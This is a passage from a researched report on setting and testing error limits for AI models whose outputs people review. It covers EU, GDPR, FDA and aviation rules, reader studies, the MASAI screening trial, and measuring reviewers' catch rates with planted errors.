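Holstein and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 on 180 people, in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. The first group earned 6 pence per correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had classified the photograph themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified the photograph themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

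| | No bonus | Bonus on every case | Bonus on low-confidence cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs classified | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer, but neither changed overall accuracy by more than about a percentage point. When every case carried a bonus, people often chose to solve a case themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway. Some had probably reached the same answer on their own, but others admitted doing it for the money. The number of overrides or "independent" decisions is therefore a poor target for a requirement.

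The targeted bonus looks better, mainly because of the seven-point gain where people tend to beat the AI. Holstein and colleagues report this gain and the small overall improvement as statistically significant, after giving more weight to participants with more precise results. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60, differences of this size (0.25 and 0.09 standard deviations) could easily be due to chance. The targeted bonus also increased mental strain and slowed people down. They got roughly 15.4 photographs right in the five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus.

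An organization can make checking easier instead of paying more for effort. For example, it can link each claim decision to the policy clause it is based on. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

### Making the weak spots predictable

Two models with the same average accuracy can need very different amounts of checking. Suppose each gets 10 of 1,000 claims wrong. The first model's errors could be anywhere, so reviewers have to check about 100 claims for each error they come across. The second model makes nine of its ten errors on the 100 claims for storm damage, so reviewers can check only those, of which about one in eleven is wrong. If they catch 70% of the errors they check, 3.7 errors remain on average after 100 checks. With the first model, reviewers with the same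 catch rate would have to check all 1,000 claims to reduce the errors to three.

Concentrating errors also reduces the reward needed to motivate reviewers. Under the simple assumptions used for planted errors, an effort of 0.5 requires a reward of 50 per correct output when the model is wrong in 1% of cases, but only about 5.6 when it is wrong in 9%. This supports the advice in a Knowledge at Wharton article to prefer AI with predictable weak spots. The article also recommends that people spend their time deciding when to trust the AI instead of monitoring it constantly.

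Developers can focus on making the model very reliable on the other 900 claims without making it worse at storm claims, and the insurer can tell reviewers that it is weak on storms. The requirement then needs a separate error limit for each kind of claim and a rule that sorts the claims before anyone sees the model's output. The rule can use a category like "claims that cite storm damage" but not "difficult claims", because a reviewer can't tell which claims are difficult without assessing them.

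The case for this design is theoretical so far, and it depends on the model staying weak on the same kinds of claims. A new version may do well on storms and badly on burst pipes, while reviewers go on checking the storm claims. The insurer therefore has to remeasure the error rate for each kind of claim with every new version, and keep checking a random sample of the claims that the model is supposed to handle well.

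## What laws and regulators ask of accuracy, oversight and advisory tools

In hiring, lending, medicine and aviation, the law may require human oversight, an accurate model or both, so an organization can't always choose how much its reviewers check or whether to have reviewers. Legislators rarely set an error rate. They usually leave the developer to choose one and justify it.

### Accuracy and oversight in the EU's AI Act

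The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These are either parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems with a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness, assessing eligibility for public benefits or pricing health insurance. An insurer's model for sorting motor claims would probably fall outside the list. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, but some fall on the deployer, who uses it.

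Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no figure and prescribes no metric, so providers choose their own. As Yorke (2026) explains in *Beyond accuracy*, Article 9 also requires providers to test the system against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand.

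A single declared accuracy figure can still mislead the deployer, because a model that rejects every job applicant is highly accurate if few of them are suitable. A useful declaration for a hiring model would give recall and precision at a stated base rate.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

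None of this sets a minimum catch rate, a limit on wrong overrides or a maximum number of cases per hour. Article 14 gives only one figure, for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration and border control. A look-alike who fools one person will often fool the other, so the second check prevents fewer errors than it might seem to.

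Article 15 covers the model's errors (p), and Article 14 covers the conditions for a high catch rate (q) and few wrong overrides (h). Neither limits the final error rate. Article 9 comes closest to doing so, because it requires the provider to judge that the risk remaining after its safety measures is acceptable. A limit on the final error rate can support that judgement only if there is evidence about q and h, which depend largely on the deployer's staff.

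*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of this bias is difficult to enforce. For example, a provider can display a warning about over-reliance, but it can't control how much time an employer gives reviewers for each case.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

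The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain.

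Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard translates a legal duty into technical specifications. Once the European Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the duties the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards, including accuracy and human oversight.

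EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and it gained harmonised status on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards in the table were still in development in July, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The draft on risk management went to national standards bodies for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

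| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating the accuracy of language processing | In development, July 2026 |

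EN 18286 is a quality management standard, so it concerns how a company organizes its work. A provider can follow it without learning how accurate its model should be or how many errors its overseers should catch. The unfinished standards may not settle this either. The two on accuracy have "evaluation methods" in their titles, so they may specify how to measure accuracy without setting a required level.

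### When a tool counts as merely preparatory

Some systems with a use listed in Annex III still escape the high-risk rules. Article 6 exempts those that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
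3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means processing personal data to evaluate traits such as reliability or performance at work. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

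In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly. The table gives some of its examples.

| What the tool does | Can it be exempt? |
|---|---|
| Files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Yes |
| Labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores them | Not as a narrow procedural task |
| Shows an official the legal provisions relevant to a decision | Yes |
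| Recommends an outcome for the case | Not as a preparatory task |
| Points out contradictions in a person's finished work | Yes |
| Checks a finished decision and gives a substantially different solution | Not as an improvement |

Adding a reviewer does not exempt a system. The Commission does not regard a tool's task as preparatory when the tool produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case, even if a person makes the decision. Most of the models discussed so far flag, score or recommend, so few would qualify for the exemption if their use were on the list.

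A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses the combined system. A disclaimer doesn't help if the provider's other material contradicts it. For example, if a company's terms of service exclude hiring but its advertising shows recruiters using the product, the system still counts as high-risk. These guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

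### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers many systems that are not high-risk under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. An organization that calls its model advisory may assume that Article 22 does not apply, because an employee makes the final decision.

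In December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

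According to the German court that referred the case, a bank would refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's credit score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, people would lose protection when one organization calculated the score and another decided on the loan. The agency would not have to give an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain a score that it had not calculated.

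The same problem can arise within a single organization. Under guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

An organization that relies on describing its tool as "advisory" therefore needs evidence that its staff exercise independent judgement. The rate at which staff agree with the model is not enough evidence, as a hypothetical example of two banks shows.

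| Applications with a low score | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when staff see the score | 95% | 95% |
| Refused when other staff judge the same applications without it | 30% | 93% |

Staff at both banks follow a low score in 95% of cases. At Bank A, the score accounts for about 65 of every 95 refusals. At Bank B, it accounts for about two of every 95, because staff would have refused nearly all the applications they refused on the other evidence alone. Only Bank B has good grounds for calling the score advisory.

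An employee's decision can be independent even if the score influences it, since a score with no influence would be useless. A bank can test for independence more directly by planting wrong scores and measuring how often staff notice that the rest of the file contradicts them. Without such tests, a bank can show only that an employee was present. Even with them, it could lose in court, because the Court of Justice set no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes too strong.

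### Advisory software in American medicine

US law pays more attention to whether the user can check the advice. In 2016, Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, which places it outside the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
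2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let them independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on these recommendations when deciding about a patient.

The first condition excludes every program in the breast-screening studies, because they all analyse X-ray images. These programs are devices even if a radiologist makes every decision. A program that suggests drugs based on a patient's records might meet all four conditions.

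The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing the software's purpose, the patients it suits, its inputs, the logic of the algorithm and the studies behind it. The software should also show when information about the patient is missing. A doctor may have no time to review this information before an urgent decision, so the FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as a device.

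The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gives a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. In January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance to say that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change makes independent review more important, because a doctor who sees only one option has nothing to compare it with.

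The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, so software may fall outside US device rules even if busy doctors never open the clear explanation its developer supplies. Developers do not have to show that doctors catch a given share of the software's errors. EU law generally treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a device that needs outside assessment, so a product that is unregulated advice in the United States can be a high-risk system in the EU.

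US rules for some regulated devices come much closer to requiring a level of performance from the person and the model together. For software that helps readers find or diagnose disease on medical images, the manufacturer must show that readers perform better when they use it as instructed. The rules list suitable measures, such as sensitivity (the medical term for recall), but set no minimum improvement. A model that is accurate alone but makes readers perform worse would fail this test, though it might pass one that measured only the model.

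### Levels of authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority the person keeps. Its 2024 concept paper distinguishes three levels, each with two parts.

| Level | What the system does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, assistance | Helps the person take in and analyse information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the person decide | Full |
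| 2A, teaming | Makes decisions and acts as the person directs | Full |
| 2B, teaming | Makes decisions and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A, advanced automation | Makes decisions and acts, with the person as a safeguard | Limited, when alerted |
| 3B, advanced automation | Makes decisions and acts without supervision | None |

The paper gives detailed guidance for the first two levels. At level 1, developers must consider whether users understand the output and can rely on it appropriately. At level 2, they must also show how the person and the system share tasks, maintain shared situational awareness and hand over control. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

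The permitted error rate comes from the safety assessment, not the level, and depends on how bad a failure would be. For large aircraft, the usual limits are about 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor failure, 10⁻⁵ for a major one, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. If taking authority away from the pilot turns a minor failure into a major one, the permitted failure rate falls by a factor of 100. The NASA derivation for a runway-sign alert relied on the minor rating, which assumed that pilots also look for the signs.

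This scheme ties the person's role to a number better than the AI Act does. Its rating depends on the pilot noticing a failure and having time to act, so it still needs evidence that the pilot will do so in time. The AI Act does not apply directly to aviation for most purposes. According to the European Parliament and Council, the laws for sectors such as aviation will eventually include requirements corresponding to the Act's Articles 8 to 15, which cover accuracy and oversight, among other things.

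### Whether the right outputs reach a reviewer

A duty to have people review uncertain outputs achieves little if the system assigns high confidence to its mistakes. Yorke tested how much this problem depends on how an organization sets up a model. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight setups, such as giving it examples or having it reason before answering. Accuracy, measured as agreement with human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

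Yorke then applied the same rule to every setup, sending an output to a reviewer if its confidence score was below 0.99. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The last row of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of the model's errors that would reach a reviewer.

| | Default setup | Reasoning step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
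| Share sent for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of the outputs not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of errors sent for review | about 65% | under 2% |

Perfect reviewers could correct about two thirds of the errors with the default setup but almost none with the other, even though the two setups are about equally accurate. An organization could also truthfully say that people review uncertain outputs in both setups.

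The figures do not show that reasoning makes models overconfident, because Yorke took each score from a single point in the model's output. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before its final answer, so the score may have had little to do with the answer. The test also covered only one task and one older model, and involved no reviewers. An organization could make the same scoring mistake without noticing, because its reviewers would receive few cases.

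Agreement between setups is not a reliable guide to accuracy either. On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same answer but the human coders gave a different one. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all the setups agreed, the default setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answer had changed. A provider that discards disputed cases before testing could therefore declare a higher accuracy for the same model.

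Yorke also analysed 37 official documents on AI in public services, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU. Both sets call on organizations to test their systems and have people oversee them, but leave important choices about metrics and thresholds to providers and public bodies. A UK testing framework gives one example threshold: reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. UK guidance also describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers, but neither set consistently requires organizations to report whether this procedure finds the outputs that need attention. Yorke proposes a short record of the model's version and setup, the cases left out of testing, the review rule and the person responsible for the assessment. Nobody has tested whether this record would improve oversight.

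### Duties to add a person without saying what for

Law professors criticised this approach before the AI Act became law. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators see a weakness in an algorithm, assume that people are better at that part of the task, and add a person. They rarely consider that the combination has problems of its own, such as a person who stops paying attention because the algorithm is usually right.

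They propose first deciding what role the person should serve, and they distinguish nine. Most of these roles require a different kind of evidence than error correction does.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, unsuitable results or bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Respect the dignity of the people affected |
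| Accountability | Bear responsibility |
| Stand-in | Represent human involvement or values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a job |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

A catch rate is a suitable measure for the corrective role, but it doesn't measure whether a rejected applicant got a proper explanation. A person may also fill one role in a way that undermines another. For example, someone who is accountable for a decision but lacks the time to check it takes the blame for the model's errors without reducing them.

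Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the person and machine as one system, with attention to design, training and working conditions. They say regulators have done this with some success for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. The US rule on readers of medical images fits this approach. Crootof and colleagues treat the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. The final Act requires deployers to give overseers training, authority and support, but still does not specify how well person and machine must perform together.

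Ben Green, whose experiments with Chen found that risk scores sometimes made decisions worse, makes a stronger objection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe and by letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the staff who use them. Before government agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. He thinks the public should then be able to review that justification.

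There is a good case for oversight duties even where people catch few errors. A duty can give staff the power to stop a system that their employer would prefer to keep running, and it gives the people affected someone to appeal to. Several of the nine roles also do not depend on accuracy. Putting detailed performance figures in a statute could do harm, because an error rate that is acceptable for sorting school applications would be far too high for emergency calls, and developers usually know more than legislators about a particular task.

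A legal minimum for the catch rate would be especially risky. In the breast-screening calculation, improving the machine on easy cancers lowered the readers' catch rate from 54% to 20%, even though the final result improved slightly. A law requiring a 50% catch rate would have allowed the old machine and banned the better one. Legislators who want more specific rules would do better to require each organization to limit the final error rate, state what its reviewers contribute and provide evidence for both. This would address much of Green's objection without setting one number for every use, although small public bodies may need outside help to produce the evidence.

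## Writing the requirement down and testing it with reviewers in place

A complete requirement for a reviewed system has nine parts. The table shows them for a model that recommends decisions on housing benefit claims. The agency, the model and the numbers are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Reviewer's role | An official approves or changes every output. The agency pays or refuses nothing before that. |
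| 2. Population of cases | New online claims, about 10,000 a month, a tenth of them from self-employed people. Paper claims and appeals are excluded. |
| 3. Final error limit | 150 wrong decisions a month (1.5%), averaged over a year. At most 20 of them refuse someone who is entitled. |
| 4. Model error limit | p at most 4% overall and 6% for self-employed people. Wrongful refusals at most 0.8% of all outputs. |
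| 5. Calibration | At each level of stated confidence, the share of correct outputs is within 3 percentage points of that confidence. |
| 6. Review share and time | 100% of claims, three minutes each, 500 hours a month |
| 7. Minimum catch rate | q at least 75% overall and 85% for wrongful refusals |
| 8. Maximum wrong-override rate | h at most 0.5% |
| 9. Events that force a retest | A new model version, prompt or supplier; new benefit rules; a different mix of claims; less time per claim; a catch rate below the minimum |

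The agency also has to define a wrong decision. Here, a decision is wrong if two senior officials, who judge the claim separately and without seeing the earlier answers, both reach a different decision. If the two officials disagree with each other, a third settles it.

At these limits, the model gets 400 claims wrong and officials correct 300 of them, which leaves 100. Officials also wrongly change 0.5% of the 9,600 correct outputs, or 48. The total is 148 final errors, two fewer than the limit of 150.

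That margin is too small, because chance alone typically moves the monthly total up or down by about 12. An agency whose true average is 148 would exceed 150 in about two months out of five and the yearly limit in more than one year out of four. Aiming for about 130 errors a month would be safer, and the same officials would reach that with a model error rate of about 3.3%.

Wrongful refusals have their own limits because someone can lose their home as a result. The model is allowed up to 80 a month, and if officials catch 85% of them, 12 remain. The requirement allows for eight more that officials introduce themselves. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes a similar division at Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for prisons, probation and parole, which has separate limits for two kinds of error. Its evaluators mark an output as "bad" if it could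 lead officials to the wrong response, such as a note that someone uses drugs when they said the opposite. They mark it as "partial" if a significant mistake causes only inconvenience, such as a task assigned to the wrong person.

Without the separate limit for self-employed people, the model could get 12% of their claims wrong and still meet the overall 4% limit if it got only 3.1% of other claims wrong.

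Officials check every claim, so the model's confidence doesn't determine which claims they see. Calibration still matters if the screen shows the confidence, because officials may look less closely at an output marked 99%.

### When a better model breaks the limit

Suppose an update from the supplier cuts the model's error rate from 4% to 2%, and officials respond by checking less carefully. The table shows the result for different catch rates, with the wrong-override rate still at 0.5%.

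| Model error rate | Catch rate | Errors officials miss | Errors officials add | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 75% | 100 | 48 | 148 |
| 2% | 75% | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| 2% | 49.5% | 101 | 49 | 150 |
| 2% | 40% | 120 | 49 | 169 |

The total exceeds the limit because of the missed errors, p(1 − q), which rise from 100 to 120 even though the model makes half as many errors. The errors that officials add hardly change. If the catch rate falls, it drops below its own minimum of 75% first. The final error limit is still met until the catch rate drops below 49.5%.

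The agency therefore needs to decide in advance which limit takes priority. It makes sense to treat the final error limit as binding and the minimum catch rate as a warning that triggers a retest. If the retest shows that the catch rate has settled at 60% because the remaining errors are harder to find, the final total is 129 errors, and the agency can lower the minimum. If the catch rate has fallen to 40%, the agency has to restore the checking or change the system.

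The update also reduces what the 500 hours of review achieve. Before it, officials removed 252 more errors than they added, or one for every two hours of work. With a catch rate of 40% after the update, they remove only 31 more than they add, or one for every 16 hours.

### What a test of the model leaves out

A test of the model alone measures only p, the model's error rate. This update clearly succeeds on that measure, halving the error rate and easily meeting the 4% limit. But with p at 2%, there could be no final errors if officials were perfect, 200 if they approved everything, and more than 200 if they introduced more errors than they corrected. More testing of the model alone cannot narrow this range.

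The model still needs its own test, and a demonstration is not enough. In the study of document tasks in financial services, Ahuja applied two standards to 72 combinations of task, model and setup. Fifty-seven met the looser standard, which required the model to get every part of at least one case right in a single run, as a buyer might see in a demonstration. Only 32 of those 57 also met the stricter standard, which required 99% accuracy over all cases and repeated runs, the same output each time for the same input, genuine citations, and confidence that helped to identify errors. Three of the other 25 failed only because their outputs changed between runs.

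The answer key also needs checking. One answer in Ahuja's key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third seemed perfect because it made the same mistake. None of the automatic checks found the error, and Ahuja noticed it only because the result looked implausible. In the benefits example, an error in the key could make an official's correct override count as wrong.

### Reader studies

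In a reader study, several people judge the same past cases with and without the model. The researchers already know the right answers, so they can measure how much the model helps and how often people correct its errors, without putting anyone at risk.

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how manufacturers should run such studies for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. One of its two main designs is the crossover study, in which readers judge half the cases with the software's marks and half without. At least four weeks later, when they have had time to forget the images, they judge the same cases again with the halves swapped. This design suits software whose output is visible from the start, like the benefits model.

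In a sequential study, readers judge each case without the software, then see its marks and can revise their answer. This design suits software meant as a second look. But readers may improve because they spend longer on the case, or they may be less careful at first because they know they will get another chance. Both effects make the software look more useful than it is. To discourage careless first judgements, the FDA suggests ending a random share of cases after the first judgement and telling readers only once they have given it.

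The agency could ask ten officials to judge the same 400 closed claims, 100 of which come with a wrong output. This gives 1,000 judgements of wrong outputs but only 100 different errors. If a few of those errors are unusually obvious, all ten officials will catch them and the catch rate will look too high. The margin of error therefore has to allow for differences among claims as well as among officials, as the FDA advises.

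In this study, a quarter of the outputs would be wrong, compared with 4% in normal work. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the study would probably overestimate the catch rate. The officials would also know that no claimant depends on their answers, which could make them more or less careful than usual. The FDA lists both problems among the possible biases of reader studies.

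The FDA also advises manufacturers not to add cases based on how the software performed on them, because this would distort the comparison between reading with and without it. But measuring the catch rate, q, requires cases that the model got wrong. The claims agency can use a representative set of claims to compare decisions with and without the model, and a separate random sample of the model's real errors to estimate q.

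Developers can also tune a model to a test set they use repeatedly. The FDA's precautions include using each case only a limited number of times, keeping developers away from the data and recruiting new readers for each study.

### A randomised trial in use

A randomised trial can avoid the artificial conditions of a reader study, because people make real decisions at their normal pace. The best-known example is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard. In the other, an AI sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

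The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the date the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The researchers decided in advance that the rate with AI must not be more than 20% higher than without it, which in effect limited the errors of radiologists and AI together.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main outcome. The table combines both papers' results with the raw counts of interval cancers from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive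 and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

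Screening with AI met the requirement with 44% fewer readings. The interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the rate without AI (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the upper bound is just below the limit of 1.20. ecancer presents this as a 12% reduction, but the interval also includes an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that AI did not make interval cancers much more common, but it does not show that AI made them rarer.

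The rise in recall is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it doesn't mean that all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next screening. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Because the groups were almost the same size and assigned at random, most of the other 65 would probably have been found later or not at all. Finding them early may still help many of these women, but that will only become clear after further screening rounds.

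The researchers checked whether the AI was safe before they had the main outcome. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they first analysed 80,033 participants and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Any organization that runs such a trial needs a similar early check in case the system does harm.

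MASAI compared two complete ways of working, so it can't separate the effect of the highlighted areas from the effect of choosing which examinations get a second reading. It also covered only one country, one type of X-ray machine and one AI system. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so a clinic with less experienced radiologists can't assume the same result.

The benefits agency could run its own trial by randomly assigning claims to officials with and without the model. Senior officials would then decide the claims again to find the errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1.5% and 2%, they would need to check about 10,800 claims in each group.

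### Planted errors during operation

An organization can keep measuring the catch rate after reader studies and trials end by planting errors for as long as the system runs. Planting errors can also motivate reviewers, but that is not its purpose here. Each month, the agency might add 250 closed claims whose outputs are known to be wrong to the officials' regular work. These would make up 2.4% of the claims officials see and add 12.5 hours of review a month.

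Planting errors to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes also changes how well they catch them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, when only 10% of the displays contained a T. The students found more of the Ts in these ordinary displays when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra ones. A catch rate measured with planted errors therefore applies only while the planting continues.

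The benefit was also specific to what the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that students directed their attention to shapes like the letter they saw most often, rather than examining more of each display.

The mix of planted errors therefore needs to match the mix of the model's real errors. Suppose 80% of the agency's planted errors are wrong income figures and 20% are errors about who lives in the household. Officials catch 85% of the income errors and 50% of the household errors, so their overall catch rate is 78%, which meets the minimum. But if the model's real errors are split evenly between the two kinds, officials will catch only 67.5% of them.

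Some planted errors are also harder to find than others. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* calculated how often airport screeners missed each stored threat image over a year. With a similar record of its planted errors, the agency could keep their difficulty constant from month to month, so that a fall in the catch rate doesn't just mean that one month's errors were harder.

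*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio that can show whether planted errors give a realistic estimate of the miss rate. The ratio is a checker's miss rate on the model's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors planted independently. If officials miss 25% of the planted errors but 40% of the real ones, the ratio is 1.6. At a model error rate of 4%, officials would then miss 160 errors a month instead of 100, and the agency would have 208 final errors instead of 148. Ghanem developed the ratio for AI systems that write and check software, but it also works for human reviewers.

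### How many errors a test needs

The number of errors needed to estimate a catch rate q to within d, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / d².

For a catch rate near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 errors. The number of cases needed to collect them depends on where the errors come from.

| Source of the 246 errors | Cases needed |
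|---|---|
| Model's own errors at p = 4% | 6,150 |
| Model's own errors at p = 2% | 12,300 |
| Planted errors | 246 |

Halving the model's error rate doubles the number of ordinary cases needed. Officials would review these 12,300 claims anyway, but someone also has to decide each one again to find out which outputs were wrong. At 15 minutes per claim, this would take a senior official 3,075 hours. Officials can review 246 planted errors in about 12 hours, and the agency already knows the answers.

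A sample of 246 errors is enough to estimate the catch rate but often too small to show that the rate meets a minimum. If the true rate is 80%, the measured rate will be below 80% about half the time, and the margin of error will then extend below 75%. For an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 75%, the agency needs about 560 errors. The sample is also too small to judge individual officials. If five officials share the 246 errors, each sees about 49, and each official's margin of error is 11 points.

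Wrong overrides happen only when the model is right, so planted errors cannot be used to measure them. Estimating a wrong-override rate of 0.5% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 4,800 correct outputs. Even that margin amounts to 19 errors a month, and the example is only two errors a month from its limit.

The agency therefore also needs a random sample of ordinary claims. If senior officials decide 500 sampled claims again each month, after ten months the sample will contain about 4,800 correct outputs and 200 of the model's own errors. The agency can then estimate p, h and the final error rate, and compare the catch rate for real errors with the rate for planted ones.

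### Signs that the review is failing

Because these samples take months to build up, managers also need quicker signs of trouble. One is an override rate far below the model's known error rate. Officials who just meet the limits in the example change about 348 claims a month, of which 300 are corrections and 48 are mistakes. If they change only 100, they can't have corrected more than 100 of the 400 errors, so the catch rate is at most 25%. In general,

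q ≤ override rate / p.

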